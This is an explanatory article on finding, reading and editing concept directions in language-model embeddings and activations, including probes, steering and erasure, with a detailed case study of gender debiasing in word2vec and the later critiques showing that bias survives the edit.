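# Directions in embedding and activation space as a tool for debugging language models, and their limits for editing behaviour

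## How a direction is found, read and edited

Language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model converts each input token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and each later step turns these vectors into new ones. Some human concepts, such as gender, sentiment and truthfulness, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, the vectors of favourable reviews tend to lie further along a sentiment direction than those of unfavourable ones.

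Researchers use such directions to debug models. To diagnose a bias, they can measure where the vectors for occupation words fall along a gender direction. To correct it, they can change the vectors along that direction and check whether the biased behaviour goes away. The correction can fail even when the diagnosis is right, and its success depends heavily on how the researchers obtained the direction and what the edit does to a vector.

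### Word embeddings and activations

A word embedding is a fixed vector for a word, learned from which words occur together in text. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained two simple networks to produce such vectors. One network predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, called skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. Words with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, and some relations between words appear as differences between vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen", when the three input words are excluded from the search. On a test of nearly 20,000 such analogy questions, where only exact matches counted, skip-gram vectors gave the right word for 55% of the questions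 about meaning and 59% of those about grammar.

A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, which limits the concepts it can represent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of "Not too bad actually", a reply that isn't negative even though it contains the negative word "bad".

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are stacks of layers that recompute each token's vector to account for context. A transformer starts with an embedding for each token, and each layer can bring in information from other tokens. An activation is the vector computed at a given layer and token for a given input. Most work on directions concerns activations in the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,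 2021) describes the residual stream at any point as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Two properties of the residual stream matter for editing. First, information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so an early change can affect everything downstream. (Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do cancel earlier information, so a model could also undo part of an edit.) Second, the vector's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get the same behaviour. There is no reason to expect a concept to sit in one coordinate, so researchers look for directions that combine many of them.

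Researchers must also choose which tokens' activations to use. Most text-generating models process text from left to right, so the activation at a word reflects only that word and what came before it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, compare "The bar closes at 4" with "The bar is made of metal". At the token "bar", the model cannot yet distinguish the two senses. Many studies therefore use the activation at the last token of a text, while others average over all tokens.

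### Inner product, cosine and projection

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … The length of a vector, written ‖a‖, is the square root of a · a. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

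Here, a direction is a vector u of length 1 that stands for a concept. The projection of a vector v along u is the inner product v · u, which measures how far v extends in that direction. For the vector (3, 2) and the direction (1, 0), the projection is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3. Reading a concept from a vector usually means computing the projection and comparing it with the values for other inputs.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that angles and lengths depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas straight lines do not. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles (cosine 0), but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. A low cosine between two concept directions is therefore weaker evidence that the concepts are separate than it may seem.

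### The claim that concepts are linear

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, against two in 2022, and found that it covers claims of very different strength. The strong form is that networks represent every feature of their inputs as a direction, and counterexamples have refuted it. Two of the models in the survey, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form is only that some features are directions. It is hard to refute because one can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. A causal form adds the requirement that one can both measure the concept with a linear readout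 and change it by adding a vector.

Lee and colleagues propose that any such claim should specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. Results on word analogies support this proposal. GloVe, another set of word embeddings, had a reported accuracy of 75% on one analogy test but below 30% on a larger one. A direction that works on the examples used to find it may also fail on others, so a debugging result should be tested on inputs that resemble the intended use.

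### Four ways to find a direction

**The difference of two word vectors.** Subtracting the embedding of "he" from that of "she" gives a candidate gender direction. The 2016 work on bias in word embeddings started from this difference. The method needs no training data beyond the embeddings, but two words rarely differ in only one respect, and the vector includes their other differences too.

To compute the **mean difference between groups of inputs**, researchers collect two sets of inputs that differ in the concept, such as honest and dishonest statements, run the model on both, and subtract one average activation from the other (d = μ₁ − μ₀). Dividing d by its length gives a direction. Averaging over many inputs cancels much of the chance variation between them, but not a systematic difference between the two sets. If the honest statements are also shorter, for example, d will partly encode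 statement length. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe taking the mean difference as the standard method in current practice.

**The weights of a linear probe.** A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a model's activations, leaving the model unchanged. For a concept with two values, a linear probe computes a score w · h + b from the activation h, and the direction is the weight vector w scaled to length 1. A probe for more than two classes gives more than one direction. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, for example, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) take C − 1 directions from a probe for C classes.

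A probe can memorise its training examples, so high accuracy alone may reflect the probe more than the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who trained a second probe on labels assigned at random to each word type. They called the gap between the two probes' accuracies selectivity. It tended to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. Accuracy also depends on the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues report that in a small model trained on records of Othello games, linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the stones as the player's or the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%.

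A probe and a mean difference generally give different directions even on the same data. The mean difference connects the averages of the two groups and ignores how widely the examples scatter around them, whereas a probe accounts for the scatter because its task is to tell individual examples apart. In one standard formula for the best linear classifier, the probe direction w is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ − μ₀ is the mean difference and the matrix Σ describes the scatter within the groups. Yao and colleagues add that the two are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. A difference vector is a displacement from one point to another, while a probe is a rule for turning a point into a score. Whether one can be used in place of the other therefore needs testing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this for truthfulness and sentiment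 in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, and the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of three models.

**A sparse autoencoder feature.** All the methods above require someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds many directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

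z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

In one common version, the function σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active features, so the network learns to reconstruct each activation from a few features. Each feature's direction is its row in the decoder matrix W_dec. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. Someone must then work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it, and the concept of interest may not have a feature.

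The labels affect the results considerably. An earlier benchmark, AxBench, found that simple baselines steered a model better than sparse autoencoders did. Jørgensen and Hansen used topic tags that people had attached to Stack Exchange posts to choose and label the autoencoders' features. These features performed nearly as well as the benchmark's reference method of light retraining, but not as well as a plain instruction in the prompt. The autoencoders' earlier failure was therefore partly due to the choice of features.

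### Three ways to edit along a direction

Once researchers have a direction u, they can change an activation v along it while the model runs. The simplest edit adds a multiple of the direction:

v′ = v + αu

This is the usual form of steering, which means changing activations along a direction to change the output. The magnitude of α sets the strength, and its sign sets which way the activation moves. Activations differ greatly in length between models, so Sadeghi and Becker make the added amount proportional to ‖v‖.

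Another edit removes the component along the direction:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

Its purpose is erasure, meaning that one can no longer read the concept from the vector. Affine editing, finally, sets the component to a chosen value b instead of zero:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Karvonen and Marks choose for b the midpoint between the average projections of the two groups.

An example shows how much the edits differ. Suppose an activation is (3, 2), the concept direction is (1, 0), and the two groups have average projections of 4 and 1, so the midpoint of the averages is 2.5.

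| Edit | The activation (3, 2) becomes | The group averages 4 and 1 become |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 2 | (5, 2) | 6 and 3 |
| Removing the component | (0, 2) | 0 and 0 |
| Affine editing to the midpoint | (2.5, 2) | 2.5 and 2.5 |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, so the gap of 3 between the groups remains. It can push a model's behaviour in one direction, but it does not make the model treat the two groups alike. Removal and affine editing both close the gap, but removal sets the component to zero, while affine editing sets it to the midpoint between the groups. In this example zero lies outside both groups, below the lower average, so removal may give the later layers a vector unlike those they received in training. When Karvonen and Marks set demographic components to zero, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers, and affine editing did much less damage.

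To edit a sparse autoencoder feature, researchers usually clamp it (fix its value at a number α) and add back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If z_f is the feature's original value and d_f is its row in the decoder, Jørgensen and Hansen's equations reduce to v′ = v + (α − z_f)d_f. This is close to affine editing, except that the encoder measures the current value and the decoder supplies the direction of the change.

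A classifier can sometimes still recover a concept after one direction is removed. Nora Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers cannot recover a two-valued concept if and only if the vectors for its two values have the same average, a result that *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) builds on. Removing the component along the difference between the averages makes them equal. Removing the component along a probe's weights generally does not, because part of the difference lies in other directions. A common remedy is to train a probe, remove its direction, and repeat with a new probe until the probes do no better than guessing. Even then, a non-linear classifier may recover the concept, and the later layers of a transformer are not linear.

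The right edit also depends on the aim. For gender bias, it can make sense to stop a model from distinguishing men from women. Singh and colleagues argue that this approach is poorly suited to toxic language, because a model that cannot tell toxic text from harmless text might produce more of it. It is better to move the activations of toxic text towards those of harmless text and leave the others unchanged. They prove that adding the difference of the means is the smallest edit of this kind that gives the two groups the same average. In the example above, this would add 3 to members of the lower group only. This edit requires knowing which group an activation belongs to.

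### Reading, use and control

A claim that a model "has" a gender direction can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Reading:** can one predict the concept from the vector?
- **Use:** does the model rely on that information when it produces its output?
- **Control:** does editing the direction change the behaviour as intended, without much else changing?

A probe with good accuracy and selectivity shows that a property can be read from a vector, but not that the model uses it, since information can be present in a vector without affecting anything the model does. Belinkov cites experiments in which the examples were built so that a property didn't help with the model's task, and probes could still learn to predict it.

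In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe can find in its activations. They used the repeated probing described above to remove grammatical properties from the final activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. If the model relies on a property, removing it should make the predictions worse. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet when this information was removed, the model's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. The model evidently did not need the information at that point, although it may have used it in earlier layers. By contrast, a probe could identify fine-grained parts of speech with 90% accuracy, and removing that information cut word prediction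 accuracy from 94% to 12%.

Deleting many directions harms a model whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions, and accuracy fell to 56%. Only the difference between that 56% and the 12% left after removing the part-of-speech directions is evidence that the model used parts of speech. Across the six properties in the study, the probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with the harm done by removal.

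These accuracies were measured when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as it mostly is in BERT's training, removing the directions for phrase beginnings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Findings about whether a model uses a property, like findings about whether the property can be read from its activations, apply to the particular task and layer tested.

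Deleting part-of-speech information ruins BERT's predictions, which is good evidence that BERT uses the information, but the deletion is not a useful correction. An edit gives control only if it changes the behaviour in the intended way and its off-target effects, the changes it was not meant to produce, stay small. Sadeghi and Becker measure one kind of off-target effect by comparing the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated sentences with and without the edit. They compare directions only at strengths that disturb predictions on these sentences equally, so that no direction looks better just because its edit was stronger. They note that these edits may still disturb the task itself unequally.

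Braun notes that steering shifts many behaviours in the intended direction on average, but has no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. A test of whether steering controls a behaviour therefore has to measure both the mean effect and how it varies across inputs.

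## The gender direction in word embeddings

Word embeddings are the simplest case of editing along a direction, because each word has one fixed vector and an edit changes it permanently. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used a gender direction to diagnose stereotypes in a popular set of embeddings and then try to remove them. The diagnosis has held up well. The edited vectors also did well on measures based on the gender direction, but later researchers could still recover most of the stereotypes from them.

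The 300-dimensional embeddings were trained on Google News articles with word2vec, the software for Mikolov and colleagues' networks. For most experiments, Bolukbasi and colleagues kept 26,377 frequent lower-case words and phrases and scaled every vector to length 1, so the inner product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them.

### Ten word pairs and one direction

The difference between two words' vectors also reflects meanings unrelated to gender. "Man" can be an exclamation or a verb, and to "grandfather" someone can mean to exempt them from a new regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

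Subtracting the male word's vector from the female word's gives one difference vector per pair, d₁ to d₁₀. If the two words in each pair differed only in gender, all ten differences would be parallel, and in practice they are not. To find what they share, the researchers used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. With pairs of words, it amounts to choosing the unit vector u that makes this sum as large as possible:

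(u · d₁)² + (u · d₂)² + … + (u · d₁₀)²

The best u is the top principal component, which was taken as the gender direction g. It accounted for much more of the variation than any other component. With ten random vectors, the principal components decline gradually in importance.

The researchers also checked that the pairs match what people mean by gender. They asked crowd workers in the United States for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and for words stereotypically associated with one gender, such as "sewing". They classified each word as female if it was closer to the female member of a pair than to the male one. Depending on the pair, this rule correctly classified 75–93% of the definitional words and 75–91% of the stereotypical ones. A direction built from words like "mother" and "father" thus picks up stereotypes almost as well as definitions. This helps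 with diagnosis but complicates editing, because removing the direction from every word would also remove the gender from "grandmother".

### Occupations along the direction

To look for occupational stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words onto the difference between "she" and "he". The words at the female end included "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian", and those at the male end included "maestro", "skipper", "philosopher" and "architect". Ten crowd workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between projections and ratings, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51. This leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained, though the researchers call the correlation strong. The projections correlated more closely (0.81) with projections from GloVe embeddings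 trained on web pages, so the pattern isn't specific to Google News or word2vec.

An association between a neutral word and gendered words is what the researchers call **direct bias**. For a set N of words that ought to be neutral, they define it as

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

where the sum runs over the words w in N. The exponent c sets the strictness. With c = 0, any word with a gender component counts fully, however small the component. With c = 1, the measure is the average size of the cosine. For 327 occupations and c = 1, the result was 0.08.

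A cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction g is small, since a random vector in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with any fixed direction. A word with that cosine has 0.08² = 0.0064 of its squared length along g, or less than 1%. The direction can rank occupations in a meaningful order even though it accounts for very little of their squared length.

A projection also doesn't show whether a stereotype comes from the training text or from the embedding method. Counting which words occur together can mislead, because writers tend to mention what is unusual. For example, "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) calculated what each word's projection would be if skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia exactly reproduced the text's co-occurrence statistics,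 and compared it with the actual projection. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the gender association hardly differed (0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embeddings). For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. The value for "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values indicate a female association.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this amplification to indirect similarity. Two words, such as "Toronto" and "Melbourne", can end up close together because they share many context words, even if they rarely occur side by side. In the same way, "nurse" and its neighbours can move towards female words through shared context words.

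### Bias between neutral words

Gender can also affect how close two neutral words are to each other, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call **indirect bias**. Their example uses the direction from "football" to "softball". They projected all the occupations onto it and listed the five closest to the softball end. To estimate how much of the similarity between two words w and v came from gender, they removed the component along g from both, giving w⊥ and v⊥, and measured how much the cosine changed:

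β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w · v)

The fraction inside the brackets is the cosine after removal, so β is the drop in cosine as a share of the original value.

| Rank at the softball end | Before debiasing | Gender share β of its similarity to "softball" | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pitcher | −1% | pitcher |
| 2 | bookkeeper | 20% | infielder |
| 3 | receptionist | 67% | major leaguer |
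| 4 | registered nurse | 29% | bookkeeper |
| 5 | waitress | 35% | investigator |

Gender accounts for two-thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", but none of the similarity between "pitcher" and "softball", because pitchers play softball. After the edit described below, words for players moved up the list and "receptionist" dropped out, though "bookkeeper" stayed in the top five.

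β measures only the similarity that runs through g, and the rest is counted as legitimate, a limit that became important later. Two occupations may also be similar in other dimensions because women do both jobs and newspapers describe the two jobs in similar terms. β misses this similarity, although it has a lot to do with gender.

### Neutralize and equalize

The correction, called **hard debiasing**, starts by deciding which words should keep their gender. The researchers searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "husband" and then selected from the results by hand, which gave 218 gender-specific words. A linear classifier trained on this list extended it to 6,449 entries from the full vocabulary of 3 million words and phrases. The researchers treated all other words as neutral.

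The neutralize step removes the gender component from every neutral word and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

This is the erasure described in the previous section, followed by rescaling.

Neutralizing isn't enough to put a neutral word at the same distance from both members of a gendered pair, because the pair may differ in other ways. In the original embeddings, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and some of that gap lies outside g. The equalize step deals with this by changing the gendered words themselves:

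1. Average the vectors of the two words, giving μ.
2. Remove the gender component from μ. The result, ν, becomes the shared non-gender part of both words.
3. Give the two words opposite gender components of equal size, √(1 − ‖ν‖²), so that both vectors have length 1.

Suppose gender is the first coordinate, "female" is (0.8, 0.6) and "male" is (0, 1). Their average is (0.4, 0.8), and setting its gender coordinate to 0 gives ν = (0, 0.8). The new vectors must have length 1, so their gender components are ±√(1 − 0.64) = ±0.6. This makes "female" (0.6, 0.8) and "male" (−0.6, 0.8). A neutralized word has 0 as its first coordinate, so it has the same inner product with both.

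Equalizing also deletes legitimate differences between words, such as the legal sense of "grandfather", which "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version that shrinks the gender components of neutral words while keeping the inner products between all words close to their original values, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

### Counting stereotyped analogies

To test the correction, the researchers generated analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y". They scored each pair of words by how closely its difference lines up with the difference between "she" and "he":

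S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

For vectors of length 1, the condition means that the cosine between x and y is at least 0.5, which keeps the two words related in meaning. Ten crowd workers then judged each of the 150 best pairs.

In the original embeddings, 29 of the 150 pairs (19%) counted as stereotypes, including sewing–carpentry, nurse–surgeon and cupcakes–pizzas. After hard debiasing, nine pairs (6%) did. The paper gives the threshold as five of the ten votes, but its published ratings match these figures only with a threshold of six. With a threshold of five, the counts are 38 and 13, so the number falls by about two-thirds either way. The number of appropriate analogies, such as queen–king, stayed about the same. On standard tests, accuracy on general analogies was 57.0% before and after debiasing, and two measures of word similarity changed by less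 than half a point.

The fall in stereotyped pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because it follows almost entirely from the formulas. After the equalize step, "she" and "he" differ only along g, and neutralized words have no component along g. The difference between two neutralized words is therefore perpendicular to she − he, so the pair scores exactly 0. Nurse–surgeon, for example, cannot appear on the new list, whatever else the two vectors contain. Only pairs with at least one exempt word can score above 0, and all nine remaining stereotypes include one, such as "hostess" in hostess–bartender and "salesman" in salesperson–salesman. The test confirms that the edit removed the direction, but it can't detect bias stored elsewhere.

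The effect of debiasing also depends on which words are exempt. Ethayarajh and colleagues checked whether the original analogies still held after debiasing, instead of generating new ones. Among analogies above a set strength, debiasing with the 2016 list of exempt words preserved 80.0% of the stereotyped ones and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones. They blame the classifier that extended the list, which had exempted terms such as "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait". They then built another direction from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife, and neutralized a word only if its projection on that direction was larger than its projection on the gender direction. With the same removal method, this rule preserved 36.7% of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones.

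### The rule that excludes the obvious answer

The analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper comes from an older procedure, 3CosAdd, which takes three words and searches for a fourth. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to …", it returns the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, doctor) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, woman)

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (*Fair is Better than Sensational*, 2019) pointed out that the standard analogy code does not allow the answer to be one of the three input words, so it could not return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", whatever the vectors were. They removed this rule and repeated some well-known queries on the Google News embeddings.

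| Query | 3CosAdd with the rule | 3CosAdd without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer_programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer_programmer |

A variant called 3CosMul, which multiplies and divides the cosines instead of adding and subtracting them, gave the same answers.

The method's successes also depend on the rule. On the general analogy test of Mikolov and colleagues, removing the rule cut the accuracy of 3CosAdd from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the method now gave answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, had already found the same pattern in other skip-gram vectors. His questions follow the order "man is to woman as doctor is to …", which gives the same 3CosAdd scores as "man is to doctor as woman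 is to …". Without the rule, the nearest word was the third word of his question ("doctor") in 93% of cases and the second ("woman") in 5%. He also tried a baseline that ignores the first two words and returns the nearest neighbour of the third. It was right on 70% of questions about plurals, so a correct answer to one of these may only show that a plural such as "bananas" lies near its singular.

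Simple algebra shows why the input word usually wins. For vectors of length 1, "doctor" scores 1 + doctor · (woman − man), since its cosine with itself is 1. "Nurse" scores nurse · doctor + nurse · (woman − man). So "nurse" beats "doctor" only if

nurse · (woman − man) − doctor · (woman − man) > 1 − nurse · doctor

If the cosine between "nurse" and "doctor" were 0.6, the gender gap between them would have to exceed 0.4, and few related words differ that much. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) argues more generally that the differences between word pairs aren't similar enough to support this kind of arithmetic.

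The answer "nurse" still suggests a gender association, because with "doctor" excluded, it ranked above "physician" and every other word. After hard debiasing, the answer to the same query became "physician", the closest to a neutral answer that the rule permits. But the original result does not support the claim that, in the embeddings, "nurse" is to "woman" as "doctor" is to "man".

Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the exclusion rule in an appendix that discusses the weaknesses of 3CosAdd and explains why they designed their own score. Their score avoids hand-picked occupations, but it also rules out repeated words, since x − x is zero. Its answers depend on the distance threshold and vocabulary size. Nissim and colleagues used it to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …" with the 50,000 most frequent words. The answer was "doctors" with a threshold of 0.8, "nurse" with 0.9 and "midwife"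 with the original 1.0. With 100,000 words and the original threshold, it was "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th in frequency and so was not in the smaller vocabulary.

Choosing which analogies to report can also introduce errors. In a 2019 paper on racial bias, Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had accidentally run the query in reverse, and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had looked through the top answers for stereotyped ones, and there was one even for the wrong query. They corrected the mistake in later versions.

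Nissim and colleagues insist that the embeddings do encode human biases, and object only to using analogies to measure them. The projections of occupations and their correlation with crowd ratings don't depend on the exclusion rule, so that part of the 2016 diagnosis still holds.

### What survives the removal

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender information remained in the edited embeddings. They used the gender direction only to label words in the original embeddings as male or female, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and then checked whether those labels could be recovered from the edited vectors.

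| Test | Original embeddings | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of two clusters with the labels of the 1,000 most gendered words | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of a classifier on 4,000 words it was not trained on | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and its share of male neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| The same correlation, occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 |

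The clustering test runs k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by distance alone, on the 500 most male and 500 most female words. Guessing would sort about 50% of the words correctly. K-means receives no gender labels, yet its clusters match gender, so gender, or something closely tied to it, must still be one of the main differences among these words.

The classifier had an advantage over the other test because Gonen and Goldberg trained it on the labels of 1,000 words and it could draw curved boundaries between the groups. Its accuracy shows that a trained system can still recover gender information from the embeddings. Both tests use strongly gendered words, so they don't show how well one could recover the labels of more neutral words. But the neighbour correlations cover the whole vocabulary. They are based on how many of each word's nearest neighbours originally leaned male.

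They ran the same tests on GN-GloVe, embeddings that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate. The clusters matched the labels for 85.6% of the words, and the classifier was 96.5% accurate. Removing gender during training therefore had much the same weakness as removing it afterwards. Both methods define bias as the component along a gender direction.

### Why the neighbours stay together

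A small example with invented numbers shows how a word can lose its gender component and keep its neighbours. Let the first of three coordinates be gender, with positive values female:

- "nurse" = (0.3, 0.9, 0.3)
- "receptionist" = (0.3, 0.9, −0.3)

Their inner product is 0.09 + 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.81, and both have a squared length of 0.99, so their cosine is 0.81 / 0.99 = 0.82. Neutralizing sets the first coordinate of each to zero. The inner product becomes 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72 and the squared lengths become 0.90, so the cosine is 0.80 and the two words are almost as close as before.

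If "captain" is at (−0.3, −0.9, 0.3), its cosine with "nurse" is −0.82 before the edit and −0.80 after it. The second coordinate still separates the two female-stereotyped words from the male-stereotyped one, and a clustering algorithm would find the same groups. That coordinate might represent care and office work, or anything else that correlates with gender in the training text. By the β measure, gender accounts for only about 2% of the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist", although the second coordinate also separates the three words by gender.

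Removing g changes the real embeddings even less, since the average occupation has a cosine of only 0.08 with g. If two words each have this cosine with g, with the same sign, and a cosine of 0.50 with each other, removing g changes the cosine between them to (0.50 − 0.0064) / (1 − 0.0064), or 0.497. Because the edit barely moved the vectors, it preserved the useful relations between words, which kept scores on the standard tests stable, but it also preserved the stereotyped relations.

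Gonen and Goldberg see this as the main practical danger. A program that screens job applications may never compare a word with "he" or "she". But if it learns from past decisions that favoured men, it can learn to rate applications higher for containing some male-stereotyped words, and the similarities that the edit leaves in place are enough for it to do the same with neighbouring words.

The two papers disagree less about the facts than this may suggest. Bolukbasi and colleagues had named indirect bias and proposed a measure for it, but they wrote that they had no ground truth for it and reported only "promising qualitative improvements" such as the softball list. Gonen and Goldberg credit them with noticing the phenomenon but object that they neither measured its extent before and after the edit nor provided a remedy. Gonen and Goldberg call the gender direction "a great indicator of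 bias" and use it to assign the labels in their own tests, but they object to treating it as the whole of the bias.

### Attempts at a more complete removal

The bias may survive because removing a single direction is not enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection works perfectly, in a limited sense, if it removes every direction that can be built from the difference vectors of the chosen pairs, rather than just the top component. The edited vectors then match those from a text in which each remaining word is associated equally with both members of each pair. The proof assumes that the embeddings reproduce the text's co-occurrence statistics exactly and that the vectors have not been rescaled before projection. The 2016 method does rescale them.

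The guarantee applies only to the chosen word pairs. Removing the difference between "man" and "woman" does not necessarily remove the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman", which may point in a different direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this is why words still cluster by gender after debiasing with only a few pairs.

In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tested the effect of removing more components from word2vec, GloVe and FastText embeddings. The top component accounted for about 48% of the variation among gendered pairs, and the top ten for more than 93%. Removing the top component brought direct bias close to zero in all three sets of embeddings. This result is nearly true by definition, since direct bias is a projection on the gender direction.

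They measured the remaining associations with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words, such as career and family words, are to male and female words. The WEAT score fell slowly and unevenly as they removed more gender components, and sometimes rose. Removing any single component changed the score little. Each further removal also changed the vectors more, and words increasingly lost their original neighbours. An alternative to working down a list of components is to train a new probe after each removal to find the next direction, as in the study of occupations in the next section.

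Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that WEAT's result can depend on the choice of gendered words. For example, "door" scores as more male than "curtain" when the test uses "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when it uses "man" and "woman". The uneven scores may therefore reflect the test as well as the embeddings. But the clusters and neighbours support the same conclusion without using WEAT.

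Another possibility is that gender lies along a curve, which no straight direction could capture. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) built non-linear versions of hard debiasing. These had no significant advantage over the linear version on WEAT and did about as well on stereotypes about professions and on indirect bias. They conclude that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias. Their results make curvature a less likely explanation for the bias that remains after debiasing. But both kinds of method leave indirect bias behind, so their similar performance doesn't show that either captures all of it.

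Word frequency may also distort the direction. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) retrained GloVe after duplicating sentences that contained "boy". The length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman, and its angles to the other pairs also shifted. Their method removes one direction associated with frequency before applying hard debiasing. On GloVe, clusters of the 1,000 most gendered words matched the labels 62.1% of the time after hard debiasing alone and 55.5% when the frequency direction was removed first. On word2vec, the figures were 74.3% and 52.3%.

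The 74.3% is well below the 92.5% that Gonen and Goldberg measured with a similar test on word2vec, so the amount of remaining bias depends on how one prepares the vectors and chooses the words. Wang and colleagues chose which direction to remove by trying several candidates and keeping the one that gave the lowest clustering accuracy, so a low score on the same test is partly a result of that selection.

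Their experiment with a system that uses the embeddings is better evidence. They trained a program for coreference resolution, which means working out who or what a pronoun refers to, and tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in different occupations. In half of the sentences the pronoun matches the occupation's stereotype, as when "he" refers to a physician, and in the other half it does not. On one type of sentence, the program scored about 29 points higher on the stereotypical half with the original GloVe vectors. The gap fell to about 20 points with hard debiasing and to 8 when the extra step was added. Much of this overall reduction came from worse performance on the stereotypical sentences, where the score fell from 77.7 to 66.0. The score on the other half rose from 48.2 to 58.3. On the other type of sentence, hard debiasing alone cut the gap from 15.2 points to 2.3.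 Accuracy on an ordinary coreference test hardly changed.

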